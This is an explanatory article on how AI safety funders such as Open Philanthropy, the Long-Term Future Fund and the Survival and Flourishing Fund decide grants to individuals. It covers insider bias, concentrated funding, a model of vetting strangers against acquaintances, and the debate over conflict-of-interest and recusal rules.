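# Insider bias, conflicts of interest and accountability in AI safety grants to individuals

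## How grants to individuals are decided, and how few donors pay for them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Philanthropy pays for much of it, and part of that money goes to individuals. A grant might cover a year's stipend for an independent researcher or a few months' pay for a physics student who wants to change fields. Many of the funders and grantees come from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. People in the movement argue about grants in public, mostly on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong.

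The debate is largely about person-based grants, which a funder decides mainly on its judgement of the applicant's ability and character, and less on the project plan. That judgement often comes from people who know the applicant. Critics say this favours insiders, meaning applicants with social or working ties to the grantmakers or their circle. They also say it hides conflicts of interest, which are ties or stakes that could bias a grantmaker's judgement, or that an outsider could reasonably suspect of biasing it. Funders reply that personal knowledge is the best evidence they have, and that strict rules would make them miss good grants.

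### The case for betting on people

The fullest defence of the practice comes from the largest AI safety funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out what he called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants may fail because a few large successes can make up for the rest. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one of the same size with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

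Karnofsky then rejected several rules that a cautious foundation would keep. Open Philanthropy would not demand strong evidence, defer to experts, expect to justify every grant in writing, or put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest, intellectual "bubbles" or "echo chambers". On this last point, he reasoned that a funder hires specialists for their deep connections in a field, so they will often be friends with the best candidates for grants. If a few projects produce most of the good, and the people best able to spot them share the funder's outlook, a rule that excludes friends may exclude the most important grants. Karnofsky, who shared a house with fellow effective altruists, used himself as an example, saying that if his friends had to step aside, he would lose some of the advice he valued most. He conceded that such ties greatly raise the risk of bias. His safeguards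 were to disclose them to the decision-makers (he did not promise to tell the public), look hard for counterarguments, and consult staff who had no ties.

The argument assumes, without showing, that closeness helps a funder find hits more often than it misleads them. Hits-based giving makes this assumption hard to check, because a funder who favours friends and a funder who picks long shots well will both have many failures, and perhaps no successes for years.

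Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, compared three ways of delegating a decision. A donor can judge each project, defer to trusted people, or set up a process, as the US National Institutes of Health do when panels of reviewers rate proposals against fixed criteria. He thought that applicants learn to game a process, and that averaging many opinions leaves little room for unusual bets. He preferred to trust people, both when donors choose grant staff and when staff choose grantees. He acknowledged that this leaves people free to decide on "relationships rather than merit", and he knew of no quick and reliable way to evaluate anyone. In his organisation's experience, the only good way was to work with the person for an extended period. If that is right, former colleagues have an advantage even when nobody intends to favour them.

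He was trying out a rule to limit how far the heads of Open Philanthropy deferred to their staff. They wanted to understand and be excited by at least half of a staff member's grants, and to see how another 40% might excite someone better informed. They would take only the last 10% wholly on trust.

The funder's current account of its philosophy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* (November 2025), keeps the expected-value reasoning and the distrust of consensus but omits the earlier passage on conflicts of interest and echo chambers. The omission does not show whether practice changed. The new account gives more weight to track records, on the ground that past performance predicts results. Applicants whom the grantmakers don't know can still have a track record. Grant staff also forecast the odds of success and follow up their forecasts.

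Outsiders have more difficulty getting endorsements. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a 2026 EA Forum discussion, includes a question under "applicant fit" about how strongly people who have worked with the applicant endorse them. How much an endorsement counts depends on whom the grantmaker knows.

### One application at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turns such judgements into decisions by scoring applications. Part of EA Funds, a group of funds that pool donations, it makes small grants, many to individuals and most concerned with AI risk. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained its procedure in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Each application goes to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add scores. If the average clears a threshold,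 the fund approves the grant. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, when the fund raised it to 2.9 because it was short of donations.

The scores are less precise than the decimals suggest. Managers mostly consider whether an application will meet the funding threshold, and choose the exact number carefully only when the application is close to it. Since further scores are optional, the "average" can be one person's score. By 2023 a single manager read most applications, with the fund's chair as a second reviewer.

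Zhang also described a typical borderline case. A recent graduate of a leading university asks for six to twelve months' pay to do research, and a mentor is keen on the project but the fund's managers are not. Signs of dedication, a better track record or exceptional talent would help the applicant. Evidence of deceit would hurt, as would rumours of bad conduct too slight for Community Health, the team that handles complaints within EA, to investigate. Because such rumours spread within a community, being known to the grantmakers can hurt an applicant as well as help, whereas a stranger has neither endorsements nor rumours to be judged on.

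To show donors what their money would fund, the two managers blended real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by how much the fund would need to raise to pay for them. With only $100,000 for six months, the fund would pay a $55,000 stipend to a "highly-recommended" PhD graduate in theoretical computer science. It would need about $7.5 million before it gave $85,000 for a year to another PhD graduate, whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results. Because these examples are composites, they cannot prove how much a recommendation matters, but the managers said that the applicant's quality and fit with the project significantly influence their assessments.

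The volume of work grew much faster than the fund's capacity. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34, or 16%. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, or 30%, at about $35,000 each. Its managers generally gave it three to ten hours a week beside their main jobs. That year brought some 17 applications a week. Five managers, the number in 2020, working ten hours each would have had about three hours per application, with all correspondence and follow-up included. (The fund also gave up mandatory detailed payout reports, its public write-ups of grants, as the load grew.)

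A higher acceptance rate does not by itself mean lower standards. The fund had moved from three rounds a year to year-round applications, which changed who applied, and it raised its threshold partway through the period. The shortage of hours matters more, because assessing a stranger takes time, and a familiar name or a trusted referee saves some of it.

### Several evaluators, or one person with a budget

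The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, divides decisions between evaluators and donors through what it calls the S-process. Several evaluators each estimate the value of giving an applicant each additional dollar, and write notes explaining their estimates. The donors then decide how much weight to give each evaluator. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get an applicant funded even when the others are unconvinced. SFF also gives invited grantors budgets for "speculation grants", which can fund projects immediately. An applicant normally needs one of these grants before the main round will consider the application on equal terms, though evaluators can now admit applicants without one.

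In regranting, a donor gives chosen individuals a budget, and they make grants at their own discretion, without a panel. Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, partly uses this method and publishes everything. It distributed about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, some of them within days. Regranting uses what regrantors already know about people, and the main control is the choice of regrantors.

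Some organisers choose evaluators partly because they know the applicants, which would disqualify a juror in court. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* promised about five evaluators for Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme with Tallinn as its main donor. They were to be selected for their general reasoning ability and for networks that include applicants and referees.

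### Where the money comes from

A few donors fund all these arrangements. According to best-guess figures for eleven AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, a little under three quarters of the total. It may give $1 billion in 2026, which would be about 56%. Both shares are based on rough estimates that count some dollars twice, since Coefficient Giving also funds organisations that make grants themselves. The figures include grants to organisations as well as individuals, so they don't show what share of stipends each donor funds.

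The drop from three quarters to 56% comes mostly from two funders. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors that already ranked second in 2025, could go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, could go from nothing to $250 million. Funding remains concentrated, with the three largest funders accounting for about nine tenths of the total in both years. Their fortunes may also be linked, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, too, are heavily exposed to AI.

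Concentration matters because an applicant wrongly rejected by one funder has few others to try. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects a certain good applicant half the time. With one funder, the applicant has a 50% chance of going unfunded. With five who judge independently, the chance is about 3%. The benefit shrinks if the five share staff, referees and opinions. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky advised funders to hesitate over a project that suits another funder, partly because that funder may have turned it down for good reasons. This is sensible for each funder, but it means that one rejection can lead to others.

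Insider bias and concentrated funding can also reinforce each other. In the *Criticism Thread* of 2023, an EA Forum discussion of Open Philanthropy, one contributor argued that technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is so hard to judge that grantmakers come to trust only people very close to them. The contributor blamed the organisation's centralised power and the community's norms on conflicts of interest rather than any particular individual.

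People who depend on one donor have a reason to keep their complaints to themselves, and critics have said that publicly attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz can hurt a grantee's chances of funding. Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff answered in late 2024 that the organization had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. This is real evidence that it doesn't demand agreement about AI, but weaker evidence that grantees can safely criticize the donor, and there is no way to count the people who stayed quiet.

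The same staff objected to the wider portrayal of Open Philanthropy as a gatekeeper. They pointed out that it declined most of what it saw, often because another funder suited the work better or the team had other priorities that quarter, so outsiders could not judge the quality of the work from a refusal. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists, had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from them in a year, and wanted more funders as large as Good Ventures.

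A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The staff disputed this figure, especially for AI governance. Both sides agreed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work. Open Philanthropy maintained that other donors had money for such work but good proposals were scarce. The critic thought that its staff never met most of the people who might have written them. Neither side could settle this by counting proposals, because a donor's known reluctance affects who applies. When there are few other funders, a refusal unrelated to merit harms an applicant as much as any other refusal.

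### Separating the funds

For years the LTFF was only a limited alternative to Open Philanthropy, despite its separate name. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, also made grants at Open Philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then ran the LTFF and its sister funds, and in its update *EA Funds* (2018), Beckstead explained that the original idea was to make grants he could not make through Open Philanthropy, but that he had found fewer of them than expected. By 2023 the chairs of both the LTFF and the sister fund for EA infrastructure worked at Open Philanthropy, which had historically provided about 40% of the LTFF's money.

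That year EA Funds announced that the two organisations would become more independent of each other. Both chairs would step down, and future chairs were unlikely to work at Open Philanthropy at the same time. One aim was to reduce the risk that either organisation's actions would harm the other. EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy, instead of making a fixed grant, would add $2 to every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million per fund.

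According to EA Funds, the LTFF had used up its match by 21 December 2023. Other donors had to give $1.75 million to fill it, so Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the matched money, more than its historical share of 40%. The match did change who decided, because other donors now had to give first. The separation was also partial because Open Philanthropy still supported EA Funds' operations. When EA Funds later rejoined CEA, the announcement, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, stated that this support was expected to continue. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) covers two such grants totalling $602,000, mainly for salaries.

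### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, a more ambitious remedy, appeared in the summer of 2026. The platform lets many funders see the same applications and most of the evaluations before they commit money. Its maker, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong and helped build the software behind SFF's rounds. The platform keeps the core of the S-process. Evaluators rank projects, and funders rank projects, evaluators or both.

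When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount both would give. Suppose one has $3 million and would give a researcher up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. The rule addresses a problem that Lightcone's staff describe in Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, which is that every charitable funder would like to go last, because whatever others pay for leaves more money for its own favourites. The rule also makes a refusal less powerful, because no funder on the platform can block another's grant.

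Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator whom donors trust with $1 million earns $20,000. The 2% fee pays for time that the LTFF's part-time managers did not have, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors, whether or not their judgments are right.

Lightcone plans to drop SFF's requirement that applicants win a speculation grant before they can compete on equal terms. This may be the most useful change for outsiders, since it removes a stage at which someone from a small invited group had to back them. Invited grantors will still be able to fund projects immediately.

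Evaluators still need a funder to bring them onto the platform or Oliver Habryka, who leads the project, to pick them. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can see an application by default. This means a good project can attract a donor the applicant has never heard of. An unfair note from a respected evaluator can reach all the donors just as easily, and the five funders in the earlier example then begin to act like a single funder.

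The money also comes from existing donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the largest funders lined up for the first round, to which Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had announced on its site that the round's grants had been decided.

The LTFF is in transition, and applicants may face delays. By recent estimates it gives about $3 million a year, down from $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. It planned to put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, and the platform has imported the LTFF's recent live applications, so Tallinn's and Moskovitz's evaluators may also have seen applications made to the LTFF in 2026.

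## Do grants favour insiders, or people the funders have reason to trust?

Funders and critics agree that people the grantmakers know do better at getting grants than strangers, but they disagree about why. Grantmakers may be favouring their friends, or they may know enough about their friends to take the risk of funding them. Either would produce much the same list of grantees, so the list alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

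### The critics' case

The best-placed critic is Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager. In a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by the fund's outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, Kagan wrote that managers had very little time and little training but a fair amount of power. She said they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so known applicants were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found effective altruists and rationalists (members of the overlapping community around LessWrong), she said, but often missed promising people outside those groups. Kagan had left the fund because of her duties on its parent charity's board after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, a large source of effective altruist funding. She didn't return because she had come to doubt a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles"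 with little supervision.

Unlike most critics, Kagan had seen the applications, so her account is good evidence that known applicants had an advantage. It does not show whether they were worse than the unknown applicants the fund rejected.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who evaluated applications for SFF in 2021, drew on the same observation to advise applicants to associate with insiders, but not so closely that an evaluator has to step aside. He gave three reasons. Insiders hear about the fund and learn what it wants. Evaluators are short of time, so they rely on what they or their trusted friends already know. And a credible EA label makes evaluators comfortable. Of these, only the evaluators' prior knowledge has much to do with an applicant's ability.

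*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, an anonymous 2023 EA Forum post, alleged that an "inner circle" of funders and grantees, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, could often get money just by asking, sometimes to cover what they had already spent. The writer worked at an organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Much of the argument concerned Constellation, an office run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy staff worked there alongside people from organisations it funded, including Redwood, and in mid-2022 there was no form for outsiders who wanted a desk. The Atlas Fellowship, which also had people there, received $1.8 million in December 2022, after Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments of that kind. The writer also objected that a senior Open Philanthropy grantmaker was married to a Redwood executive.

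The post's main example of money given on request was wrong. The author had written that Open Philanthropy bailed out Future Forum after the conference took place in August 2022. The lead organiser replied with the dates of three approval emails, all sent before the conference, and explained that the budget had included an emergency reserve. The author retracted the claim. Without it, the post shows that funders and grantees were close but identifies no grant that resulted from this. The author attributed the lack of proof to grantees' fear of losing their funding.

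The 2023 criticism thread on Open Philanthropy opened with a list of well-funded technical alignment organisations, all in the Bay Area. The poster inferred that close connections with Open Philanthropy's staff were almost necessary for funding. A commenter pointed out that the list covered only some of the organisations with large grants. Because it included only Bay Area organisations, the list can't show that living there was a condition of funding.

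The thread also offered a more ordinary explanation, that people who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because others in the field live there and being near them helps their work. Those who have been there longest often run the organisations or make the grants. They share offices, friends and parties, and some of them date each other. On this account, nobody designed an inner circle, but a researcher in London is still outside it. The contributor who described this scene doubted that regranting would change much, because the likeliest regrantors were people who already received grants. Elsewhere, someone who had turned down a part-time grantmaking job, partly because of these dynamics, recalled grantmakers asking informally for opinions of applicants, a habit that helps friends of friends.

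The LTFF has also funded work on pandemics, and a specialist in airborne disease was stunned by how few real experts EA drew on in that field. The specialist blamed a preference for friends, and friends of friends, who seemed "value-aligned", meaning that they shared EA's goals. When someone from the fund asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected applicants, the specialist offered to discuss them in private, and admitted not having a clear picture of how widespread the problem was. The specialist also did not claim to be able to judge the AI grants, so the complaint applies to AI safety only by analogy.

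### What funders learn from knowing people

In 2019 readers asked why so many LTFF grantees had past dealings with the fund's managers. Oliver Habryka, then one of those managers, answered that he had turned down some good plans because he had no time to find out whether the applicants could carry them out. Checking a stranger took at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews, testimonials and a closer look at the plan. If 100 people applied and the managers could reject half of them early, they would still have to spend 250 to 500 hours within a month checking the rest, on top of their other jobs. He expected that without these checks the average grant would do more harm than good.

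He also thought interviews gave poor evidence, because the applicant is trying to look competent and the grantmaker is trying to see past the performance, and that a few hours of solving a problem together revealed more. He didn't think trust required friendship, and he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees whose grants he wrote up. A referral from someone with a public record of good judgement could help an applicant, and so could thoughtful comments on the EA Forum or LessWrong. Strangers can write such comments from anywhere, though anyone who does so for long enough becomes a kind of insider.

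One remedy is to pay people to do the vetting, and Kagan wanted managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal was wary because, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected applications she thought very good or overlooked a serious drawback. She couldn't tell when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself. SoGive, another EA grantmaker, had done better with junior staff, who joined calls with applicants and wrote notes for senior colleagues. It also gave every applicant feedback. But Caleb Parikh of EA Funds doubted that the method would scale, since he put SoGive's round at 26 applicants and the LTFF's at about 1,000 a year. Known applicants therefore have an advantage partly because of how much funders choose to spend on vetting.

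Funders also point out that anyone may apply. The LTFF's managers decided in 2026 to close the fund, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says they wanted to preserve a place where people could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". About $0.9 million of the remaining money was to go to a successor with open applications, the Transformative AI Fund. The announcement says the successor has a new name because the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, which is the same reasoning the managers had applied to grantees. Open applications mean that funders read proposals from strangers, but funders still have to judge whether those strangers are any good.

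*Request for Feedback* (2020), by Habryka, set out a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the LTFF. A commenter suggested appointing managers with fewer ties to the Bay Area, and Habryka replied that he was already the only manager who lived there. This was a fair answer to the idea that a single local scene controlled the fund, but he also predicted that if friendship barred managers from voting, very often only one of them could vote on a proposal. Managers who lived far apart still had friends in common among the applicants. His point about location is also out of date, because by 2023 EA Funds strongly preferred an LTFF chair who lived in the Bay Area, and its other full-time staff and many of the fund managers worked from Berkeley.

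### A model of acquaintances and strangers

A small model helps to separate favouritism from better information. Suppose applicants' quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, among acquaintances and strangers alike. The funder cannot see quality, q, directly. It sees a signal s = q + e, where the error e has a standard deviation, σ, of 0.5 for acquaintances and 2 for strangers. Noisy signals deserve less weight, and the best estimate of an applicant's quality is

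s / (1 + σ²).

Estimated quality is 80% of the signal for an acquaintance but only 20% for a stranger. If the funder supports everyone whose estimated quality exceeds 1, an acquaintance needs a signal above 1.25 and a stranger needs one above 5.

| Group and bar | Share funded | Average quality of those funded | Expected quality of a grant exactly at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, bar at 1 | 1.3% | 1.16 | 1 |
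| Acquaintances, bar at 1 | 13.2% | 1.45 | 1 |
| Acquaintances, bar at 0.75 | 20.1% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Acquaintances, bar at 0.5 | 28.8% | 1.06 | 0.5 |

With the same bar for everyone, acquaintances are ten times as likely to get a grant. Unequal funding rates therefore don't prove bias.

Good results from acquaintances don't disprove favouritism either. In this model, favouritism means a lower bar for people the funder knows. At 0.5, the damage is visible because funded acquaintances do worse on average than funded strangers. At 0.75, the funder still applies a lower bar to acquaintances, but those it funds do better on average than funded strangers, so it could easily conclude from its results that it is being fair.

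Grants that barely passed the bar are better evidence. Among these, applicants the managers knew should do about as well as strangers if both faced the same bar, and worse if the fund favoured people its managers knew. A fund that scores its applications, as the LTFF did, could split these grants by whether a manager knew the applicant and compare the results. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a comparison.

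A funder can apply a lower bar to its friends without meaning to. If it tries to hold every applicant to a bar of 1 but overrates its friends by half a point, it makes the same decisions as in the bottom row.

Even the fair funder is hard on outsiders. An applicant of quality 2, better than about 98% of the field, is funded 93% of the time as an acquaintance and 7% of the time as a stranger. So the critics can be right that good outsiders lose, even where they are wrong about the motive. If better vetting halved the error for strangers, from 2 to 1, the funder would support 7.9% of them instead of 1.3%, with no change in the bar. It is unknown whether Habryka's five to ten hours per stranger would reduce the error that much.

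The example uses invented numbers and assumes that both groups are equally good, but either group could be better. Grantmakers meet many people through work in the field, which may make their acquaintances better than average. But they also meet people because those people are likeable or share their opinions.

### Measured evidence

The closest data from within EA cover grants for building the EA community, not for AI safety. *Which Community Building Projects Get Funded?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, late 2019) sorted three programmes' grants by recipients' geographic networks. Just over half the money went to people or projects closely tied to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% went to European efforts. The author disclosed that they had sought funding unsuccessfully at least once and would probably benefit from a change. CEA replied that the community itself was concentrated, with 53%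 of local groups in Europe, and that the groups in Oxford and London were among the strongest.

The gap between 53% and 85% is large, but one figure is a share of groups and the other is a share of money. The author also classified grantees by past ties, so a grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard counted towards Oxford. The analysis has no list of rejected applicants or measure of quality, so, like the funding rates in the model, it can't distinguish favouritism from good judgement.

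There is better evidence about who had the chance to apply. One of the programmes, EA Grants, began a round in 2018 that accepted applicants only by referral. It gave out about $850,000 in that round, some 80% more than in the public round before it. This excluded people without a referral before anyone could compare them with applicants the funders knew.

Science funders keep better records. *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, 1997) compared the publications of 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council with reviewers' ratings of their scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4. Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored about 0.22 points higher than other equally productive applicants. Women scored about 0.21 points lower than equally productive men. The council did not let reviewers score applicants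 they were tied to, so the bonus came from the reviewers' colleagues. When Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the study in 2008 with newer applications to the council, they again found a bonus for affiliation, of about 15%, but no penalty for women.

Publications may not capture everything a committee should reward. A reviewer's former student could have strengths that the reviewer had seen and mentioned to colleagues. AI safety funders make the same argument about the people they know.

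Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured information and bias separately. Li linked nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the committees that judged them, and counted reviewers as close to an applicant's work if they had cited it. The committees had permanent and temporary members with similar expertise, but the permanent ones had more influence. Li could therefore compare applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Li measured quality by later publications and citations, which were available even for many rejected applications because the researchers often did the work anyway.

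Reviewers were both more biased and better informed about work close to their own. Each additional permanent committee member whose work was close to an applicant's raised that applicant's chance of funding by a few per cent, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But these members' knowledge also helped committees tell strong applications from weak ones. The benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from the bias, and Li estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%.

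This is the best quantitative support the funders have, but it is fairly weak support for person-based grants. Li's reviewers were close to the applicants' work but not necessarily to the applicants, and they decided in committees. A grantmaker who shares an office with an applicant may learn as much about the work but also grow fond of the person. At the LTFF, a single manager read most applications. A net gain as small as Li's could become a loss if the ties were more personal or the checks weaker.

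### Judging projects apart from people

If strangers are at a disadvantage because funders know little about them, funders could try to rely less on knowing the applicant. Sophie Kim proposes in *What's wrong with grantmaking* that funders judge a project separately from the person who will run it. Applicants now have to work out what the field needs, design a project and show they can carry it out, all in one application. Kim would have full-time strategists identify the gaps. Funders would then publish detailed plans, and people would apply to carry them out.

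Parts of this exist. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes in its Launch Sequence series and $1,000 for each idea, even if the author doesn't want to do the work. It then helps find money and a project lead. Atlas Computing is recruiting full-time strategists.

Outsiders with good ideas would gain most, because nobody has to vouch for someone who only supplies a plan. Capable outsiders without a plan would also gain, because once a plan is public, a funder can give every candidate the same trial task, which would reduce the error in judging strangers.

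The funder would still have to judge whether a given person can run the plan, and people the funder already knows have an advantage there. A search for a project lead will probably start with people the searchers know. Kim expects the best strategists to be people with long experience of AI safety, so insiders would also choose most of the plans. The split suits a conference or a software tool better than independent research, where the plan may change every few weeks and the funder is relying mostly on the researcher's judgement.

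One commenter on Kim's post proposed a bigger change, which was to give small sums to many applicants and, where possible, pay for work after it is done. The commenter argued that references are unreliable because people have little incentive to be honest in them, and that colleagues from a software job may not know whether someone could found an organisation. Finished work, in the commenter's view, is easier to judge than how promising a person is. Small first grants would give strangers a record that funders could check. Paying afterwards would remove most of the need for trust, but only people with savings or another income could afford to wait for the money.

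## Conflicts of interest: step aside, or declare the tie and vote?

Funders who rely on people they know need a rule for conflicts of interest. The conflicted person can step aside (recusal) or declare the tie and still vote. The most detailed argument about this in AI safety funding began in February 2020, when Oliver Habryka posted the LTFF's draft policy in *Request for Feedback*. Until then, the fund's managers had told one another about their ties but had no precise definition of a conflict, and any of them could veto a grant.

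### The LTFF's draft of 2020

The managers expected to make many grants to people they already knew, so the draft required recusal in few cases and tried to compensate with openness.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Can the manager vote? | Who learns of the tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, now or within the past year; close family | No | Colleagues only, as a rule |
| Housemate; partner in a substantial relationship that ended over a year ago; someone who employs or funds the manager's partner or very close friend | Yes | The public, if the fund makes the grant |
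| Close friend; collaborator on a significant project | Yes | Colleagues, and possibly the public |
| Ordinary friend | Yes | Nobody has to |

Close friends were people who had spent about four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in small groups. A significant project was one with at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work at stake. The draft did not make clear whether these ties had to be made public. Habryka's replies suggest that he wanted them to be, since he planned to disclose close friendships for a while and let donors judge whether they had led to bad grants.

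Because recusals stayed private, public reports would omit the closest ties but include some weaker ones. A manager could keep a tie private by giving up the vote.

The draft also listed warning signs for managers to weigh for themselves, such as an applicant's financial trouble, a favour owed, an intense retreat together or an old quarrel. A quarrel would bias a manager against the applicant, but the fund didn't publish rejections, so donors would never learn of a tie that had contributed to one. Habryka regretted this and didn't know what else to do.

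A draft policy for all of CEA's funds had a separate rule for grants to a manager's own organisation. An organisation counted if the manager worked or volunteered there, had worked there in the past year, expected to work there, sat on its board or had a substantial financial interest in it, or if it employed the manager's partner or a close relative. The manager could not propose such a grant, argue for it or help approve it, but could oppose it and answer colleagues' questions neutrally.

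This was much stricter than the rule on housemates. A manager who had left a research group eleven months earlier had to stay out of decisions about its funding, but could vote on a stipend for someone they lived with. Most individual applicants do not apply on behalf of an organisation, so the looser rules would have covered most grants that depend on judging a person.

### The argument over recusal

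Several commenters thought the draft was too lax. Will Bradshaw wanted managers to step aside when close friends or active collaborators applied, and to declare ordinary friendships. Ozzie Gooen was surprised that a fund whose managers lived in different places treated recusal as a last resort. One manager could be the applicant's contact and another could decide, much as employers have someone else interview a candidate whom a colleague recommends. Applicants who were friends with a manager would also feel less awkward if that manager weren't judging them.

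Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers couldn't spend more than an hour together on each grant, so if the informed manager stepped aside, the others would have to reject the application or take that manager's word for it. If they took the manager's word, their votes would appear independent but mostly reflect trust in a colleague. He preferred to count the conflicted manager's vote, perhaps with less weight, and to put more effort into finding outside references.

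A commenter called Larks drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem, arguing that other managers should research the application themselves, because the policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager in effect still makes the decision. By comparison, a US Supreme Court justice who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote. By Habryka's account, the other managers didn't have time to do the research.

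Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, saw little downside to recusal. He argued that the other managers could still vote, the recused manager could still tell them about the applicant, and the others would have to investigate the grant more thoroughly, which Habryka had said he wanted. Habryka replied that in his experience recused managers stopped arguing for a grant, which made it much less likely to happen. He also argued that recusal would punish applicants for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know projects they liked.

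Neither of them had figures. Habryka had seen the fund's decisions from inside, so his account deserves weight, but it describes only how one busy committee handled recusal. A fund could ask the recused manager for a written reference, as it would ask anyone else who knew the applicant.

Ben Pace, who defended the draft, compared grantmakers to chief executives, who often make sensible decisions about firing people they are close to. But a chief executive who keeps an incompetent friend in charge of sales will probably see sales fall, while a fund may not learn for years, if ever, that a research grant was a mistake.

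Public disclosure also had opponents. One anonymous commenter argued that past relationships should never appear in a grant report, because applicants might decide not to apply, or might agree to publication under pressure and regret it. Another commenter proposed letting applicants ask for a particular manager's recusal, which would make it unnecessary to publish the relationship. Habryka was open to this. Grantees would see the write-up before publication and could then ask for a new vote without that manager.

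He was less willing to make the policy vaguer, which some commenters wanted so that it wouldn't put off conservative donors. He said that more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, and that the general policies in place had done almost nothing about them.

An outside board could settle hard cases in private. Habryka had suggested one, but he worried that its members would have even less time than the managers and that nobody would feel responsible. Hamish Hobbs described a lighter system from the Australian Public Service. Officials report any tie that might look improper, a senior manager decides how to handle it, and the agency keeps a record that it doesn't publish. Hobbs thought a fund could often do this in one exchange of emails. Managers would no longer judge their own conflicts, though donors would have to trust whoever judged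 them instead.

### EA Funds reverses the default

EA Funds later chose an interim policy close to what Vollmer had defended. Vollmer, then its head, posted the policy in an EA Forum comment that *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (Kaufman, 2023) dates to 13 January 2022. A manager with a potential conflict, such as a close friendship or a shared home, had to tell the fund's chair that it existed, but not what it was, and nobody had to tell the public. By default, the manager then took no part in the discussion or the vote, and gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. Colleagues could still ask for the manager's opinion, as they would ask a referee.

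The policy made an exception for cases where recusal would leave nobody able to judge the application. EA Funds would first consider passing the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to a much worse evaluation or none, once the chair and the executive director had discussed extra safeguards.

A critic on the EA Forum disagreed, arguing that it is better not to fund a project that can't get funding without a close friend's vote. The critic said it is often very hard to tell whether work on AI risk helps or harms, which leaves plenty of room for self-deception. Habryka also thought that unvetted grants could do harm, so funders can't treat every missed grant as a loss. But the exception depends on a friend's judgement being better than no check at all, and it may still be.

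Managers followed the default less strictly than its wording suggests. Later in 2022, Vollmer's successor said the advice was often to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion without voting. Linch Zhang of the LTFF at first stepped aside for even small conflicts. By then Zhang always stepped aside for romantic partners, very probably for housemates and employers, and probably for close friends, but usually just declared other ties.

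### The housemate who is the only expert

Suppose an applicant wants a year's pay for research in a narrow part of AI safety, and the only manager who understands the subject is the applicant's housemate.

Under the 2020 draft, a manager who lives with an applicant tells colleagues and can still evaluate the project and vote. Colleagues may ask for outside references. If the fund approves the grant, it tells the public that the two live together.

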